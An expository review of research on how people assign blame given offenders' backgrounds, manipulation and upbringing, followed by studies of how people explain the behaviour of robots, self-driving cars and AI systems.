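People consider this evidence deliberately, but they also react emotionally to the event and the people involved. On Alicke's account, a negative reaction leads people to exaggerate how much control the offender had, demand less evidence against her, or look for facts that support blaming her. He calls this blame validation. People blame by default and often adjust too little for mitigating circumstances.

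Alicke's model gives causal histories more ways to affect blame than the path model does. It treats control as a matter of degree. Anything that removes a person's options, including an internal incapacity, can reduce her control even if she acted intentionally. A background can also change how people feel about the offender before they consider any evidence. If the clerk's coworkers feel sorry for her, they may conclude that she had little choice, but if they already dislike her, they may ignore her background or use it against her.

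In one of Alicke's experiments, people judged a driver who crashed while speeding home to be more of a cause of the accident if he was going to hide cocaine than if he was going to hide a gift for his parents. Alicke argues that the driver's motive is irrelevant to who caused the crash. Malle and colleagues reply that people may have assumed that the man with the cocaine drove faster and less carefully. Nobody asked the participants whether they assumed this, so Malle's explanation is as untested as Alicke's.

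Malle and his coauthors have a better reply to another set of experiments, in which a homeowner hears noises, finds a man going through his daughter's dresser, and shoots him dead. People blamed the homeowner less if the man turned out to be a burglar with a long criminal record than if he was the daughter's boyfriend, fetching some clothes for her. Some of the experiments included a third group, who didn't learn who the man was. They typically blamed the homeowner about as much as people who read about the boyfriend did. Only learning that the man was a burglar reliably changed blame, by *lowering* it, and a desire to blame somebody out of grief over the boyfriend can't easily explain that.

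Monroe and Malle ran four studies that tested more directly whether people want to blame. People first rated how much they blamed someone and then received new information about whether he had acted intentionally, what his reasons were, or whether he could have prevented the outcome. They changed their ratings about equally in both directions, whereas people who want to blame should raise their ratings more readily than they lower them. Their final ratings also matched, on average, those of another group who had received all the information at once.

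This is good evidence that people can revise their blame fairly when they learn facts that clearly bear on it. It doesn't show that they would be as fair about a background story, which was not among the kinds of information that Malle and colleagues report comparing. In the first study of Jim and his roommate, however, a vice moved people's blame more than three times as far as a virtue did. Alicke could cite this in his favor, but a simpler explanation is that people already knew Jim took the ice cream, so they may have found it a little hard to believe that he is honest.

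In the studies of Jim, his character affected how much people blamed him even when his intentions were clear. That is hard to explain if character matters only as evidence about someone's intentions, as Malle and his coauthors suggest. Dislike of Jim doesn't easily explain the results either, because poor hygiene didn't make people blame him more.

Alicke's argument also matters for judgments of intention. Knobe, too, thinks moral judgment can affect them. In Knobe's experiment, about 80 percent of people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. But when Guglielmo and Malle let people choose the most accurate of several words, 86 percent said he harmed it "knowingly" and only 1 percent said "intentionally." A researcher who asks only whether the clerk shredded the file intentionally could misread the answers in the same way. If a sad story about her past lowers the ratings,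 people may just be using the only question they were asked to say they blame her less.

Malle and colleagues propose a way to tell the two theories apart. Information that creates a general desire to blame should change every judgment in the same direction, while information that people use as evidence should change only the judgments it bears on. We could apply this to the old office by measuring several judgments at once. If the office makes people sympathetic, they should think the clerk acted less intentionally, caused less of the damage and did less harm. If it only suggests that she thought the file was useless, they should change only their judgment of her reason.

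### Anger and verdicts

Psychologists also disagree about what blame is, and so about what an explanation must change to reduce it. Alam and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, distinguish two views. One is that blame is a cool judgment that somebody did wrong and deserves criticism. The other, which they favor, is that blame is a hostile attitude that includes anger and a low opinion of the offender. Malle and his coauthors hold that blame often comes with anger but doesn't require it, since people can calmly rate how much a fictional character is to blame.

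Both sides agree that people consider intentions, reasons and justifications before they blame. Alam and Gill give the example of a man who interrupts a woman. We may be angry with him because we think he doesn't respect women, and stop being angry when we learn that he is deaf in one ear and didn't hear her. The explanation changes both our judgment of him and our anger, because it shows that he didn't mean to interrupt.

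A coworker who hears about the clerk's old office could stop being furious with her but still think that she destroyed the file on purpose, for a bad reason, and deserves a reprimand. Alam and Gill think that people who have become less hostile are more likely to try to persuade an offender than to punish her. On their view, the coworker would blame the clerk less, while on Malle's view she might blame the clerk as much as before. A researcher who wants to know whether background explanations reduce blame should therefore ask about the anger and the verdict separately.

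## Blame for agents shaped by their past or by other people

In six experiments, *He Never Willed to Have the Will He Has* (Gill and Cerce, 2017) found that people blamed offenders less after learning about their lives. The offenders were roughly like a man who enjoys humiliating others and humiliates a colleague on purpose, for no good reason. According to the path model, people who know he acted this way have little cause to blame him less when they learn how he came to enjoy it.

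Michael Gill studies this partly for practical reasons. In a summary for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, he argues that harsh blame often makes things worse, and cites research linking harsh prison conditions to more reoffending. People rarely think that a violent criminal acted by accident, was unable to choose or had a justification, so Gill wanted to know what else could soften blame.

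### Choosing an act and choosing a character

A life-history narrative, which Gill and Cerce call a historicist narrative, tells how a wrongdoer acquired a bad character through an unfortunate life. It goes further back than a causal history such as "she is a secretive person," since it would also explain how the clerk became secretive, perhaps because her parents used everything she told them against her.

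The offenses in the six experiments ranged from being intellectually arrogant and dismissive of others to committing several murders after a history of torturing animals. The narratives reduced blame in every case.

Gill and Cerce distinguish two meanings of free will. Freedom of action is the power to choose among alternatives at the moment of acting. Control of self-formation is the degree to which an agent is the source of her own character and motives. Medical Xpress (2017) illustrates the difference with a woman who is angry at the world. Her freedom of action depends on whether she can control her anger instead of acting on it, and her control of self-formation depends on whether she set out to become an angry person. She may well have the first without the second.

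This is roughly what participants thought about the offenders. They saw an offender as able to make new choices in the present, whatever had happened in his past. But the narratives made them think he had less control over what sort of person he had become, and in Gill and Cerce's mediation analyses this change accounted for the drop in blame. Stories about an offender's biology also reduced blame, but by lowering his perceived freedom of action, which fits the earlier findings on chemical imbalances and brains.

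### Testing the explanation

The questions about perceived freedom of action were probably sensitive enough to detect a change, because they did detect one for the biological stories. They could still have missed a very small drop, but a drop that small could hardly explain much of the reduction in blame.

It is harder to be sure that people blamed the offenders less *because* they thought the offenders had not formed their own characters. The researchers controlled who learned an offender's life story but could only measure whether participants then thought he had formed his own character. Someone who has softened toward an offender for another reason may be more willing to agree that he never chose to be cruel. Rose and Nichols raised a similar objection to the bypassing studies.

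A stronger experiment would vary self-formation directly. All participants could read about the same miserable childhood, and half could also read that the offender later saw what he was becoming, liked it, and worked to become crueler. If Gill and Cerce are right, his childhood should excuse him much less in the second version.

Gill and Cerce did find evidence against some rival explanations, including that people blame an offender less because they think he has already suffered, and that his life story makes the offense seem less intentional. If the second explanation were right, participants' judgments of intention should have accounted for the drop in blame. The stories may have shifted those judgments slightly, but that does not seem to be why blame fell.

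A defender of the path model could reply that the stories made the agent seem less able to understand norms, an ability the model already requires for blame. A man who grew up among people who constantly humiliated one another may not understand how wrong it is to humiliate someone. He would still seem able to choose, so questions about his freedom of action wouldn't reveal this poorer understanding. The reply works better for arrogance than for murder, since nearly everybody knows that murder is wrong, including people with terrible childhoods.

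### Less spite, the same pressure to improve

The narratives also made participants less keen to make the offender suffer, for example by destroying his property or publicly humiliating him. But participants were just as keen to pressure or encourage him, without violence, to become a better person.

This fits the finding about freedom of action, since it makes little sense to press someone to improve if he can't choose to act differently. It also means that "blame fell" is a slightly misleading summary, at least for anyone who thinks of blame as a judgment that someone did wrong and ought to do better.

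The experiments support only half of the original claim about background explanations. A person's background can reduce blame without making her act seem less intentional or making her seem less able to choose at the time. Knobe and Malle thought that explaining a tidy desk by the owner's parents would threaten her sense of freedom. Gill and Cerce's distinction suggests Knobe and Malle may have been partly right, since citing her parents could make her seem less responsible for being a tidy person while leaving her free to stop tidying.

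These results may not apply to every causal history. The clerk's old office is an ordinary fact about her training, not a misfortune, and takes one sentence to mention, whereas a life-history narrative describes how someone came to be bad. Gill's experiments also concern the effect of a life story on blame, so they don't show whether the story would reduce blame more than a sympathetic reason would.

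It is also unclear how well the stories would work outside an experiment. Gill says his laboratory still wants to find out when they succeed in jury deliberations and personal conflicts. In court, the defense usually tells the story, which may make jurors suspicious of it.

### A plot and a blunder

In the cases described so far, nobody in the offender's past wanted him to turn out as he did. If someone had, people might excuse the offender more, either because of what happened to him or because another person intended the result. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw tried to isolate the effect of that other person's intention.

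Their participants read about a small Eastern European country in the 1950s whose government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores. The city runs out of food. Some industrial workers hear on the government news channel that a nearby village has plenty, so they raid it, steal the food and kill innocent people. In one version, the government planned all of this to start a war. In the other, it destroyed the machinery and food by mistake and feels terrible about the result. The workers are equally hungry in both versions, and nothing suggests they know what the government intended.

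The 78 participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid (4.35) than when it had blundered (5.32). The workers faced the same shortage either way, so the difference must come from the government's intention or from something participants inferred from it.

A second experiment, with 334 people, made the two versions more alike. The government always planned an attack on the village of Shaki, and the workers attacked either Shaki or Nobi, a village on the other side of the country. Participants blamed the workers slightly less for attacking Shaki. The match with the government's plan may have seemed to excuse them, but the workers' motives offer a simpler explanation. They had heard that Shaki had food, while their reason for raiding Nobi is much less clear. People may have blamed them more for killing villagers who might have had nothing to steal.

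Phillips and Shaw propose that the government's intention reduces blame for the workers, who know nothing about it, because people see the government as controlling the workers from a distance. In a third experiment, participants agreed more strongly that the government "made" the workers attack, or caused them to, when it had planned the attack. This judgment accounted for about a third of the drop in blame.

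Phillips and Shaw also checked the opposite order, in which people first blame the workers less and then conclude that the government made them do it. They rejected it by a very narrow margin. The 95 percent confidence interval for their preferred order (-0.608 to -0.007) barely excludes zero, and the interval for the opposite order (-0.002 to 0.328) barely includes it.

Later experiments in the same article added three other stories and gave clearer results. In one, with 405 people, judgments that the manipulator "made" the other person act accounted for about two thirds of the drop in blame. In the last experiment, with 300 people, some participants instead rated how much the *situation* had caused the act. They gave similar ratings whether or not anyone had intended the situation, so they don't seem to have imagined a worse famine when the government was plotting.

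In entrapment, police induce someone to commit a crime. Phillips and Shaw conclude that a juror may blame a defendant less if the police created the temptation to catch him than if they created it by accident. This is slightly strange, because he was equally tempted in both cases.

### From a pigeon to a mind-controlling drug

Murray and Lombrozo ran seven experiments, each with 480 participants, to find out which of a manipulator's intentions excuse the person who acts. For example, a government that manipulates hungry workers into a raid might intend only the raid, or also the deaths that follow.

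In one of the six stories, Cedric is having breakfast at a bistro in Manhattan. A tourist at the top of a skyscraper wants to kill him and drops a pill into the coffee of a businessman at the next table. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone. He jumps up on purpose and knocks the table over, and Cedric falls backward onto his head and dies. In another version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, which splashes the businessman. He would rather kill somebody than be scalded, so he jumps up to kill Cedric.

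The businessman means to kill Cedric in both versions. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants in the first experiment agreed at 5.55 that he deserved blame when a pigeon had started it, and at only 3.38 when the tourist had drugged him. (These figures, like those below, are averages across all six stories.)

The other experiments changed the pigeon case into the murderous tourist case one step at a time. People's judgments of the businessman's responsibility did not change reliably when the nut came from a clumsy human instead of a pigeon, when the tourist dropped it on purpose, or when the tourist foresaw that the businessman would jump. People held the businessman somewhat less responsible if the tourist *wanted* him to jump, and less again if the tourist also wanted Cedric to die. Responsibility fell most when the tourist used the drug instead of just splashing the businessman with coffee.

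The drug, which bypasses the businessman's normal way of forming desires, also changed how free he seemed. Participants still agreed that he exercised free will when the tourist planned the whole thing but used only a nut (5.23), but they disagreed when the tourist used the drug (2.78).

Two of the experiments included the same version, in which the tourist plans Cedric's death and uses only a nut, but the businessman's average blame was 4.68 in one and 5.30 in the other. This makes the middle steps less convincing, because the gap is slightly larger than the effect of the tourist's wanting Cedric to die, which was 0.55 points. The drug's effect, about 1.7 points, is far too large for a gap of this size to cast doubt on it.

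Murray and Lombrozo also noticed that people held the tourist less responsible if the businessman meant to kill Cedric, even though the businessman did nothing until after the tourist had dropped the nut. So some of the excuse seems to come simply from two people intending the same death. Murray and Lombrozo explain this by how much the death depends on each person. Someone who intends a result will usually find another way if the first fails, so the result depends less on anybody else. The tourist's part clearly excused the businessman more than the reverse only when the tourist used the drug.

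### How much blame moves to the manipulator

The following table shows how blame for the manipulator and for the manipulated person changed each time an experiment made the manipulator's role more deliberate or more invasive.

| What changed | Study | Blame for the person who acted | Blame for the manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government planned the raid instead of causing it by mistake | Phillips and Shaw | 5.32 → 4.35 | 5.05 → 6.27 |
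| The workers attacked the village in the plan instead of another one | Phillips and Shaw | 4.27 → 3.89 | 6.01 → 6.05 |
| The tourist wanted the businessman to jump instead of only foreseeing it | Murray and Lombrozo | 5.72 → 5.31 | 3.63 → 4.78 |
| The tourist also wanted Cedric to die | Murray and Lombrozo | 5.23 → 4.68 | 5.08 → 6.08 |
| The tourist used a drug | Murray and Lombrozo | 5.30 → 3.61 | 5.87 → 6.47 |

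The fall in one party's blame did not match the rise in the other's. When the tourist wanted the businessman to jump, the tourist's blame rose nearly three times as much as the businessman's fell. When the tourist used a drug, the businessman's blame fell much more than the tourist's rose, though the tourist's blame was already close to the top of the scale. The workers were blamed slightly less for attacking the planned village, while the government's blame hardly changed.

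Phillips and Shaw tested the idea of a transfer more formally. Participants thought far worse of a manipulator who had intended the harm. But their belief that he had made the other person do it, not their low opinion of him, accounted for how much they excused that person. People can therefore blame a manipulator heavily and still blame the person he manipulated. In the first row of the table, even the workers in the government's plot received a good deal of blame.

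### A child raised to kill

The cases of the hungry workers and the drugged businessman are poor models of an upbringing, because the government changed the workers' circumstances but not their characters, and the drug changed the businessman in a moment. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, studied a case closer to a life history, in which a man's character is the result of someone else's plan.

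Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the deep self*, describes the experiment in detail. All 240 participants read about Bill, who hates a woman called Mrs. White. He thinks carefully about his desires and values, kills her, and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. They also read about Dr. Z, an expert at indoctrination who wants Mrs. White dead. Dr. Z plans to take an infant from an orphanage and teach him to hate her, rewarding the right behaviors and scripting the major events of his life. He has already done this successfully with five other children. (This is probably the human case closest to a developer training an AI system.)

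Half of the participants read that Dr. Z raised Bill in this way. The other half read that another family adopted Bill at the last minute, and that he came to hate Mrs. White purely by chance. He ends up with the same desire in both versions and kills her just as deliberately. Participants who read that Dr. Z had raised him agreed less that he killed her of his own free will, was in control and was morally responsible. But they still leaned, on average, toward holding him morally responsible.

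Sripada thought that manipulation excuses people by damaging their decision-making. Bill may have false information about Mrs. White or may never have learned that killing is wrong. Alternatively, his hatred may hide what he really wants deep down. In a statistical model, participants' answers to questions about these two kinds of damage accounted for 82 percent of the effect of Dr. Z's plan. If this is right, Bill's history matters mainly because it damaged his decision-making, and hardly at all because he never chose it.

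But participants seem able to answer some of the questions just from the facts they were given. One question, meant to measure what the real Bill wanted, asked whether he killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to." Participants who had read that Dr. Z never touched Bill would naturally disagree, whatever they thought about his deep self, so their answers partly reflect which version they read.

Björnsson concluded from new data that most of the effect does not come from doubts about Bill's deep self. In his view, people doubt that Bill acted freely and that the killing reflects who he really is largely because they think factors outside his control ultimately explain what he did. This is close to what Gill and Cerce found, because a man whose motives come from factors outside his control has little control of self-formation. Both agree with Sripada that a history excuses, but not about why.

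Björnsson also considers the worry that Dr. Z's plan might not have determined what Bill did, which he connects with Gorin's reply to Sripada, *What Makes an Intuition a Compatibilist Intuition?* (2013). He grants that results could have been different if the story had made the plan determine Bill's actions. But he doubts they would have been, since the plan's success with five other children suggests that Bill was very unlikely to turn out otherwise.

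The experiment doesn't show whether people excuse Bill because of his upbringing or because Dr. Z intended the killing, since one version has both a hateful upbringing and a plan, and the other has neither. An obvious addition would be a version in which a bitter aunt raises Bill and complains about Mrs. White every day, but never imagines that he will kill her. If people excused that Bill as much as Dr. Z's Bill, the plan would not matter.

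A study by Feltz comes closer to this comparison. According to Murray and Lombrozo's summary, Feltz found that people excused an agent significantly less when a brain tumor had "manipulated" him than when a person had. Feltz also included a case of cultural training, but the average rating of the agent's responsibility fell below the midpoint only when another person had directly implanted his desires. So it probably matters that someone intended the result, and an ordinary cultural background seems to leave the agent mostly responsible.

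Philosophers who think that an agent's past matters in its own right sometimes compare responsibility to a sunburn. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if it looks just like one, and two people with identical minds might differ in responsibility because of how their minds came to be that way. Taylor and Maranges (2020), in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, found in three experiments that a substantial number of people did not hold agents responsible if they had been manipulated in the past. They argue that everyday judgments of responsibility therefore depend to some extent on an agent's history, contrary to earlier research.

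### Robert Harris and everybody else

Philosophers were discussing offenders' life stories long before psychologists tested how such stories affect blame. In his 1987 essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*, Gary Watson considers Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978. The crime was callous, and Harris seems thoroughly cruel. Watson then describes how Harris's parents abused and rejected him as a child. On Watson's account, readers become ambivalent, feeling outrage at the man and sympathy for the child he had been. They may also wonder whether the same childhood would have made them as cruel. Few will conclude that Harris killed the boys by accident or couldn't help it.

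Gill and Cerce's participants had similarly mixed reactions. They thought the offender could choose, yet they no longer wanted him to suffer. But the last of Watson's thoughts is hard to limit to Harris. Like everyone else, Harris did not choose his childhood. A kind woman did not choose the loving parents who made her kind. If people excuse Harris because he isn't the source of his own character, it seems they should excuse everyone, and stop giving kind people credit.

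According to De Marco and Cyr, philosophers writing about free will commonly make a similar argument from cases like Bill's. These philosophers start with a manipulated agent who intuitively isn't responsible for what he does. They then claim that he doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person whose actions are the inevitable result of earlier events. They conclude that if earlier events determine everything we do, none of us is responsible.

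Those who think that people can be responsible even if their actions are determined have two main replies. One is that manipulation damages an agent's ability to judge and decide, while ordinary causes don't. The other is that a manipulated agent whose abilities are intact is responsible, however odd that seems. Sripada's results would support the first reply if his questions measured what he thought they did. Murray and Lombrozo also defend a version of it. When the person who acted had meant to cause the death, their participants on average denied his responsibility only if the manipulator had bypassed his normal thinking, which ordinary causes don't do.

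Their answer works well for the businessman but less well for Harris, whose parents did not drug him. His upbringing presumably affected his actions through what he came to believe and want, as everyone's does. Nobody raised him in order to have those boys killed, so he also had no manipulator. If his past reduces blame, neither bypassing nor another person's plan can explain why.

Most people don't seem to extend the excuse to everyone. Most of Nahmias's participants, for example, still thought the Ertans deserved credit or blame when genes and upbringing determined everything they did. Some other studies have found that people become more lenient after reading claims that threaten their belief in free will. But Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) warn that some of this research is in doubt, because other researchers have failed to replicate a well-known finding about how such claims affect people's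 own behavior.

Perhaps a life story leads people to excuse an offender because it describes particular people doing terrible things to a particular child. Nahmias's participants learned that the Ertans had upbringings, but not what those upbringings were like. Björnsson and Persson's account would predict a difference, because a vivid and unusual past stands out as an explanation and an ordinary one does not. A researcher could test this by describing, in as much detail as Gill and Cerce might use, how an arrogant man's cheerful and doting parents made him arrogant. Like Harris, he did not choose his parents, but it would be surprising if people excused him as much.

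## How people explain the actions of robots and AI systems

Suppose the clerk's office buys an AI system to manage its records, and the system deletes a client's file. One coworker explains that it was trying to free up storage. Another thinks it took the file for a duplicate, and a third suspects a bug in last week's update. The first two explanations look just like reasons, while the third is a cause explanation. If people explain machines' behavior the way they explain each other's, background explanations may also change how they judge machines. Otherwise, the findings about arrogant men and hungry workers may have little bearing on AI.

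### Matching people and robots

In *How people explain action (and autonomous intelligent systems should too)* (2017), Malle and Maartje de Graaf, a researcher in human–robot interaction, argued that people assign humanlike traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations of what these agents do to follow the same framework as explanations of human behavior.

A fair test of this prediction has to compare humans and robots doing the same things. If people gave fewer reasons for a robot that sweeps the floor than for a woman who quits her job, the difference might come from the behaviors rather than from who performed them. People also have to see the behavior similarly in both cases, because they explain intentional and unintentional behavior differently no matter who does it. De Graaf and Malle therefore collected people's judgments of human and robot behaviors, and in 2018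 they published a set of behaviors that people judged similarly for both, along with some differences they found.

In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf cite *People's explanations of robot behavior subtly reveal mental state inferences* (2019) as evidence that people spontaneously explain robot behavior with the same tools they use for human behavior. These tools include choosing among causes, reasons, causal histories and enabling factors, choosing between beliefs and desires, and choosing whether to add a phrase like "it thought."

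People's explanations of a robot's behavior can suggest what they assume about its mind, without anyone asking them whether it has one. For example, somebody who says that a robot turned around "because the hallway was blocked" seems to assume that the robot noticed the blocked hallway.

These are early results, from before most people had talked to a chatbot. The claim that people use the same tools to explain robots and humans is also modest. It would be true even if people gave reasons for nearly everything the clerk does and for only a third of what a robot does. People can also explain a robot's action, but not the clerk's, by saying that somebody programmed it. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, credit de Graaf and Malle with proposing a separate category for such answers, which are closely related to training-history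 explanations.

### Why the robot watered the plant

Kopecka and Such asked what explanations people would expect from a household robot. In November 2023 they recruited 180 adults in the UK and showed each a picture of one of three robots. The robots were Toyota's Human Support Robot, the small humanoid Nao, and Nadine, which looks like a woman. On a scale of human-likeness from 0 to 100, they score about 10, 46, and 97, respectively. Each participant then read about 10 actions, drawn at random from a list of 26, and wrote down how they would expect the robot to explain each one.

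The wording of the question mattered. In a pilot, the researchers asked participants how the robot should explain its action. When the robot had suggested a popular cafe nearby, one participant answered, "Try this cafe." The researchers then changed the question to "Why did the robot do it?"

The researchers sorted the 1,800 answers by whether they implied a human mental capacity (thinking, perceiving, desiring, feeling or choosing). One researcher coded every answer, and another independently coded half. Their agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

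Most answers implied a mental capacity, even for the robot that looked least human. The proportion was 64 percent for Toyota's robot, 72 percent for Nao and 74 percent for Nadine. Nearly all of these were about perception, desire or thinking. Only four mentioned a feeling and two a choice.

The effect of appearance is weak: human-likeness had a correlation of 0.18 with the number of such answers, and no single category of mental capacity correlated reliably with appearance. Kopecka and Such describe their study as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. They calculated about twenty correlations for the explanations alone, so we should expect about one to look significant by chance. The high proportion of such answers for all three robots is more interesting, but it depends a lot on how they coded the answers.

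The next table gives some of their examples. The last column is a guess at how Malle's coders would classify each answer, since Kopecka and Such leave a formal comparison to future research.

| Their category | Example | Probable category in Malle's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | It knows the user's temperature preferences | Reason (belief) |
| Perception | The fridge was empty | Reason (belief, without "it thought") |
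| Desire | To keep the plant healthy | Reason (desire, without "it wanted") |
| Feeling | It was fed up with being inside | Reason, because the feeling has an object |
| Choice | It hung up the washing instead of using the dryer, to save money | Reason (desire) |
| Technology (not a mental capacity) | It was dark and its sensors were triggered | Cause, or a belief in technical words |
| Instruction (not a mental capacity) | Somebody programmed it to separate lights and darks | Disputed |

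The figure of two thirds to three quarters is probably an upper estimate of how many answers treated the robot as having a mind. "To keep the plant healthy" counts as evidence that the participant attributed a desire to the robot, but the purpose could belong to the robot's owner or designer. People can say that a garden sprinkler waters plants to keep them healthy without thinking that the sprinkler wants anything. "The fridge was empty" is similarly ambiguous, because it could also explain why an automatic ordering system bought milk, whether or not we would call that the system's reason.

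The category of thinking also mixes reasons with background. It includes answers that the robot knows something and answers that it learned a behavior by watching and imitating people. An answer about imitation explains how the robot came to behave as it does, like the remark about the clerk's old office. We therefore can't tell from these results how often people cite causal histories for robots.

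The two answers about choice don't show that people think robots are unable to choose, because Kopecka and Such counted an answer only if it mentioned an alternative, such as the dryer. The clerk's friend doesn't mention alternatives either when he explains that she shredded the file because she wanted the shelf space, though he surely thinks she had some. The study had no human comparison, so we don't know how many people would have mentioned a choice if a housekeeper had hung up the washing. The same goes for feelings, which are rarely the reason anyone does laundry.

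Kopecka and Such suggest that people find emotional machines eerie, and they cite research showing that people more readily say that robots think and act than that they feel. This is plausible, but the result may be explained just as well by the fact that the robot was doing chores, since participants might have mentioned feelings if it had smashed a plate.

Appearance affected two other kinds of answer. The more human the robot looked, the less often people expected it to mention sensors or other technology, or to say that its user had told it to do something. They mentioned its programming about equally often for all three robots. Perhaps people think of Toyota's robot as a tool that carries out requests and feel more reluctant to order Nadine around. Kopecka and Such also consider that people may not want to talk to her, since 14 descriptions of her used words like "eerie," compared with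 3 for each of the other robots. If the first suggestion is right, a more humanlike machine might draw attention away from the person who gave the instruction.

These studies cover routine chores. Wang, Calandra and Kloes (2025), however, reviewing earlier work in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, point out that people mostly expect explanations from a robot when it makes an error or does something unexpected. A coworker is much more likely to ask why the records system deleted a client's file than why it filed an invoice correctly. People may be quicker to blame the program when the machine does something wrong, but studies of successful chores can't show whether they are.

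### A car with a purpose

Self-driving cars allow a neater comparison, because a car can make exactly the same movement with or without a human driver. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior*, Gyevnar and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,300 explanations of what cars did in 14 driving scenarios. Participants rated teleological explanations, which give the purpose of an action, as significantly better than counterfactual ones, which state how things would have gone if something had been different. For example, a teleological explanation of a lane change might be that the car moved over to reach an exit, while a counterfactual one might be that it would have stayed in its lane if the truck ahead had been faster.

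Of everything the researchers measured, how much participants saw an explanation as being about a purpose best predicted how good and trustworthy they found it. Whether the car was autonomous or had a human driver made no difference to the perceived purpose or quality.

This supports de Graaf and Malle's prediction. It is particularly relevant to explainable AI, a field that tries to make AI systems understandable, because researchers there usually describe the causal mechanism behind an output. But a good explanation isn't necessarily one people would come up with themselves, and Kopecka and Such warn that people may not prefer the explanations they expect from a robot.

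Explaining an action by its purpose also doesn't require attributing a mind to the machine. If an autonomous car changes lanes to reach the exit, the passenger who typed in the destination wants to get there, and the car may not need a desire of its own. We could test this with a car whose purpose conflicts with its passenger's, such as one that takes a slower route to save its battery. People who still found the purpose a good explanation would have to attribute it to the car or its maker rather than the passenger.

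### From folk concepts to explainable AI

Malle's categories reached explainable AI largely through reviews. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller argues that designers of systems that explain themselves should start from how people explain their decisions to one another. He cites de Graaf and Malle's claim that people will expect explanations of AI to use the same framework they use for human behavior. Later researchers have adopted the framework itself. For example, *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) adapts a diagram of it from de Graaf and Malle's 2017 paper, including reasons, causal histories and enabling factors.

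Thellman and de Graaf want robots to explain their intentional actions by beliefs and desires, and their accidents by mere causes. To do this, a robot must be able to tell the two apart. It would also have to select the few beliefs and desires that matter, because people don't want to hear every goal and rejected plan the system tracked.

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Alon Jacovi and colleagues used the same ideas to criticize existing methods. They ask what a person understands from an explanation of an AI system's behavior. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan application, and an explanation method highlights the word "freelance." The applicant will probably take this as the system's reason and conclude that it thinks freelancers don't repay their loans. But the method may have shown only that deleting the word changes the output.

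In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff goes further and denies that these methods reveal a model's reasons for its classifications. People often assume in informal discussions that they do, and Zerilli, as well as Baum and colleagues, have explicitly defended that view. Malle's two conditions for a reason, subjectivity and rationality, seem to favor Graff, at least in the case of the loan, because showing that a word influenced the output doesn't establish that either condition is met.

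One can also explain an AI agent by its goals without examining its inner workings at all. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional policy graphs*, propose a method for software agents whose inner workings are inaccessible. It has roughly four steps:

1. Someone watches the agent and guesses what it finds desirable, such as delivering a dish in Overcooked, a video game about cooperating in a kitchen.
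2. She describes the situations the agent can be in with a few plain phrases. "Near the delivery area," for example, might mean no more than two spaces away.
3. From the observations, the method estimates how likely the agent is to take action *a* in situation *s*, written P(*a*|*s*), and how likely this is to lead to a new situation *s′*, written P(*s′*|*a*,*s*).
4. These probabilities indicate how strongly the agent is committed to the supposed desire. If the commitment exceeds a chosen threshold, the method attributes an intention.

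The user can then check how much of the behavior these intentions explain and how often the agent fulfills them. If the agent often wanders with no apparent purpose, she may have missed one of its desires. If it seldom fulfills an intention, she may have set the threshold too low.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the desires hypothesized, not verified. They warn that without such checks, explaining an opaque agent becomes "an exercise in anthropomorphism" that risks self-deception. They are especially worried about explanations from large language models, which they consider unreliable but which the public trusts a great deal. Their method also applies to human drivers, so it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to machines. A high score means only that the hypothesized desire predicts what the agent does. It doesn't show whether the agent has anything like a desire, though most users may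 not care about that.

### Belief or manner of speaking

When a coworker says that the records system "thought the file was a duplicate," she may mean that the system literally has thoughts, or she may just find this a convenient way to talk about a program. We take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance when we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict and explain its behavior. In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, Datteri (2025) explains that people can take this stance toward a robot without believing that it really has beliefs. Datteri also notes that few researchers in human–robot interaction have set out to study whether people believe that robots have minds.

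Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, consider it well known that people anthropomorphize robots when they interpret and explain their behavior. How literally people mean these explanations is disputed.

A view in between is that people treat social robots as both machine and character, according to a theory covered in Stanford News' *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots* (2023). A man pats a toy dinosaur, and it closes its eyes as if content. When it freezes, he turns it over to check the batteries. On this view, he could call the dinosaur happy in the way that we call Hamlet unhappy, sincerely but knowing that Hamlet is fictional. The theory suits the toy dinosaur well but the records system less well, since nobody designed that system to portray anyone. A chatbot with a name and a friendly manner might be closer to the dinosaur.

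To find out which of these a person has in mind, a researcher needs measures on which they come apart:

| Measure | Someone who means it literally | Someone who finds it convenient |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the act in her own words | Cites beliefs and desires | Cites beliefs and desires |
| Says whether the system has a mind | Says yes | Says no |
| Predicts what it will do when misinformed | Predicts a mistake | Also predicts a mistake, if the stance is any use to her |
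| Hears a technical explanation that predicts equally well | Still thinks the belief was real | Can drop the belief without losing anything |
| Decides how to treat it | Has some reason to consider what it wants | Has no such reason |

Most of the research relies on free explanations, which are therefore a poor way to settle the question. This is especially true for language models, because they produce explanations of their own. If a chatbot writes "I thought you wanted the short version," a user who repeats this to a colleague may only be reporting the message. Kopecka and Such suggest conversational ability as a factor for future studies, and it could easily matter more than a humanlike face.

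When people are asked directly whether robots have minds, their answers differ from what their free explanations suggest. Kopecka and Such compare their results with an earlier study by Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese, who asked people outright about robots' mental capacities. People in that study attributed minds only to robots that looked human to a certain degree, whereas most answers about Toyota's robot in Kopecka and Such's study implied that it could perceive, want or think. One explanation they offer is that people perceive a mind automatically and unconsciously but become more cautious when asked about it.

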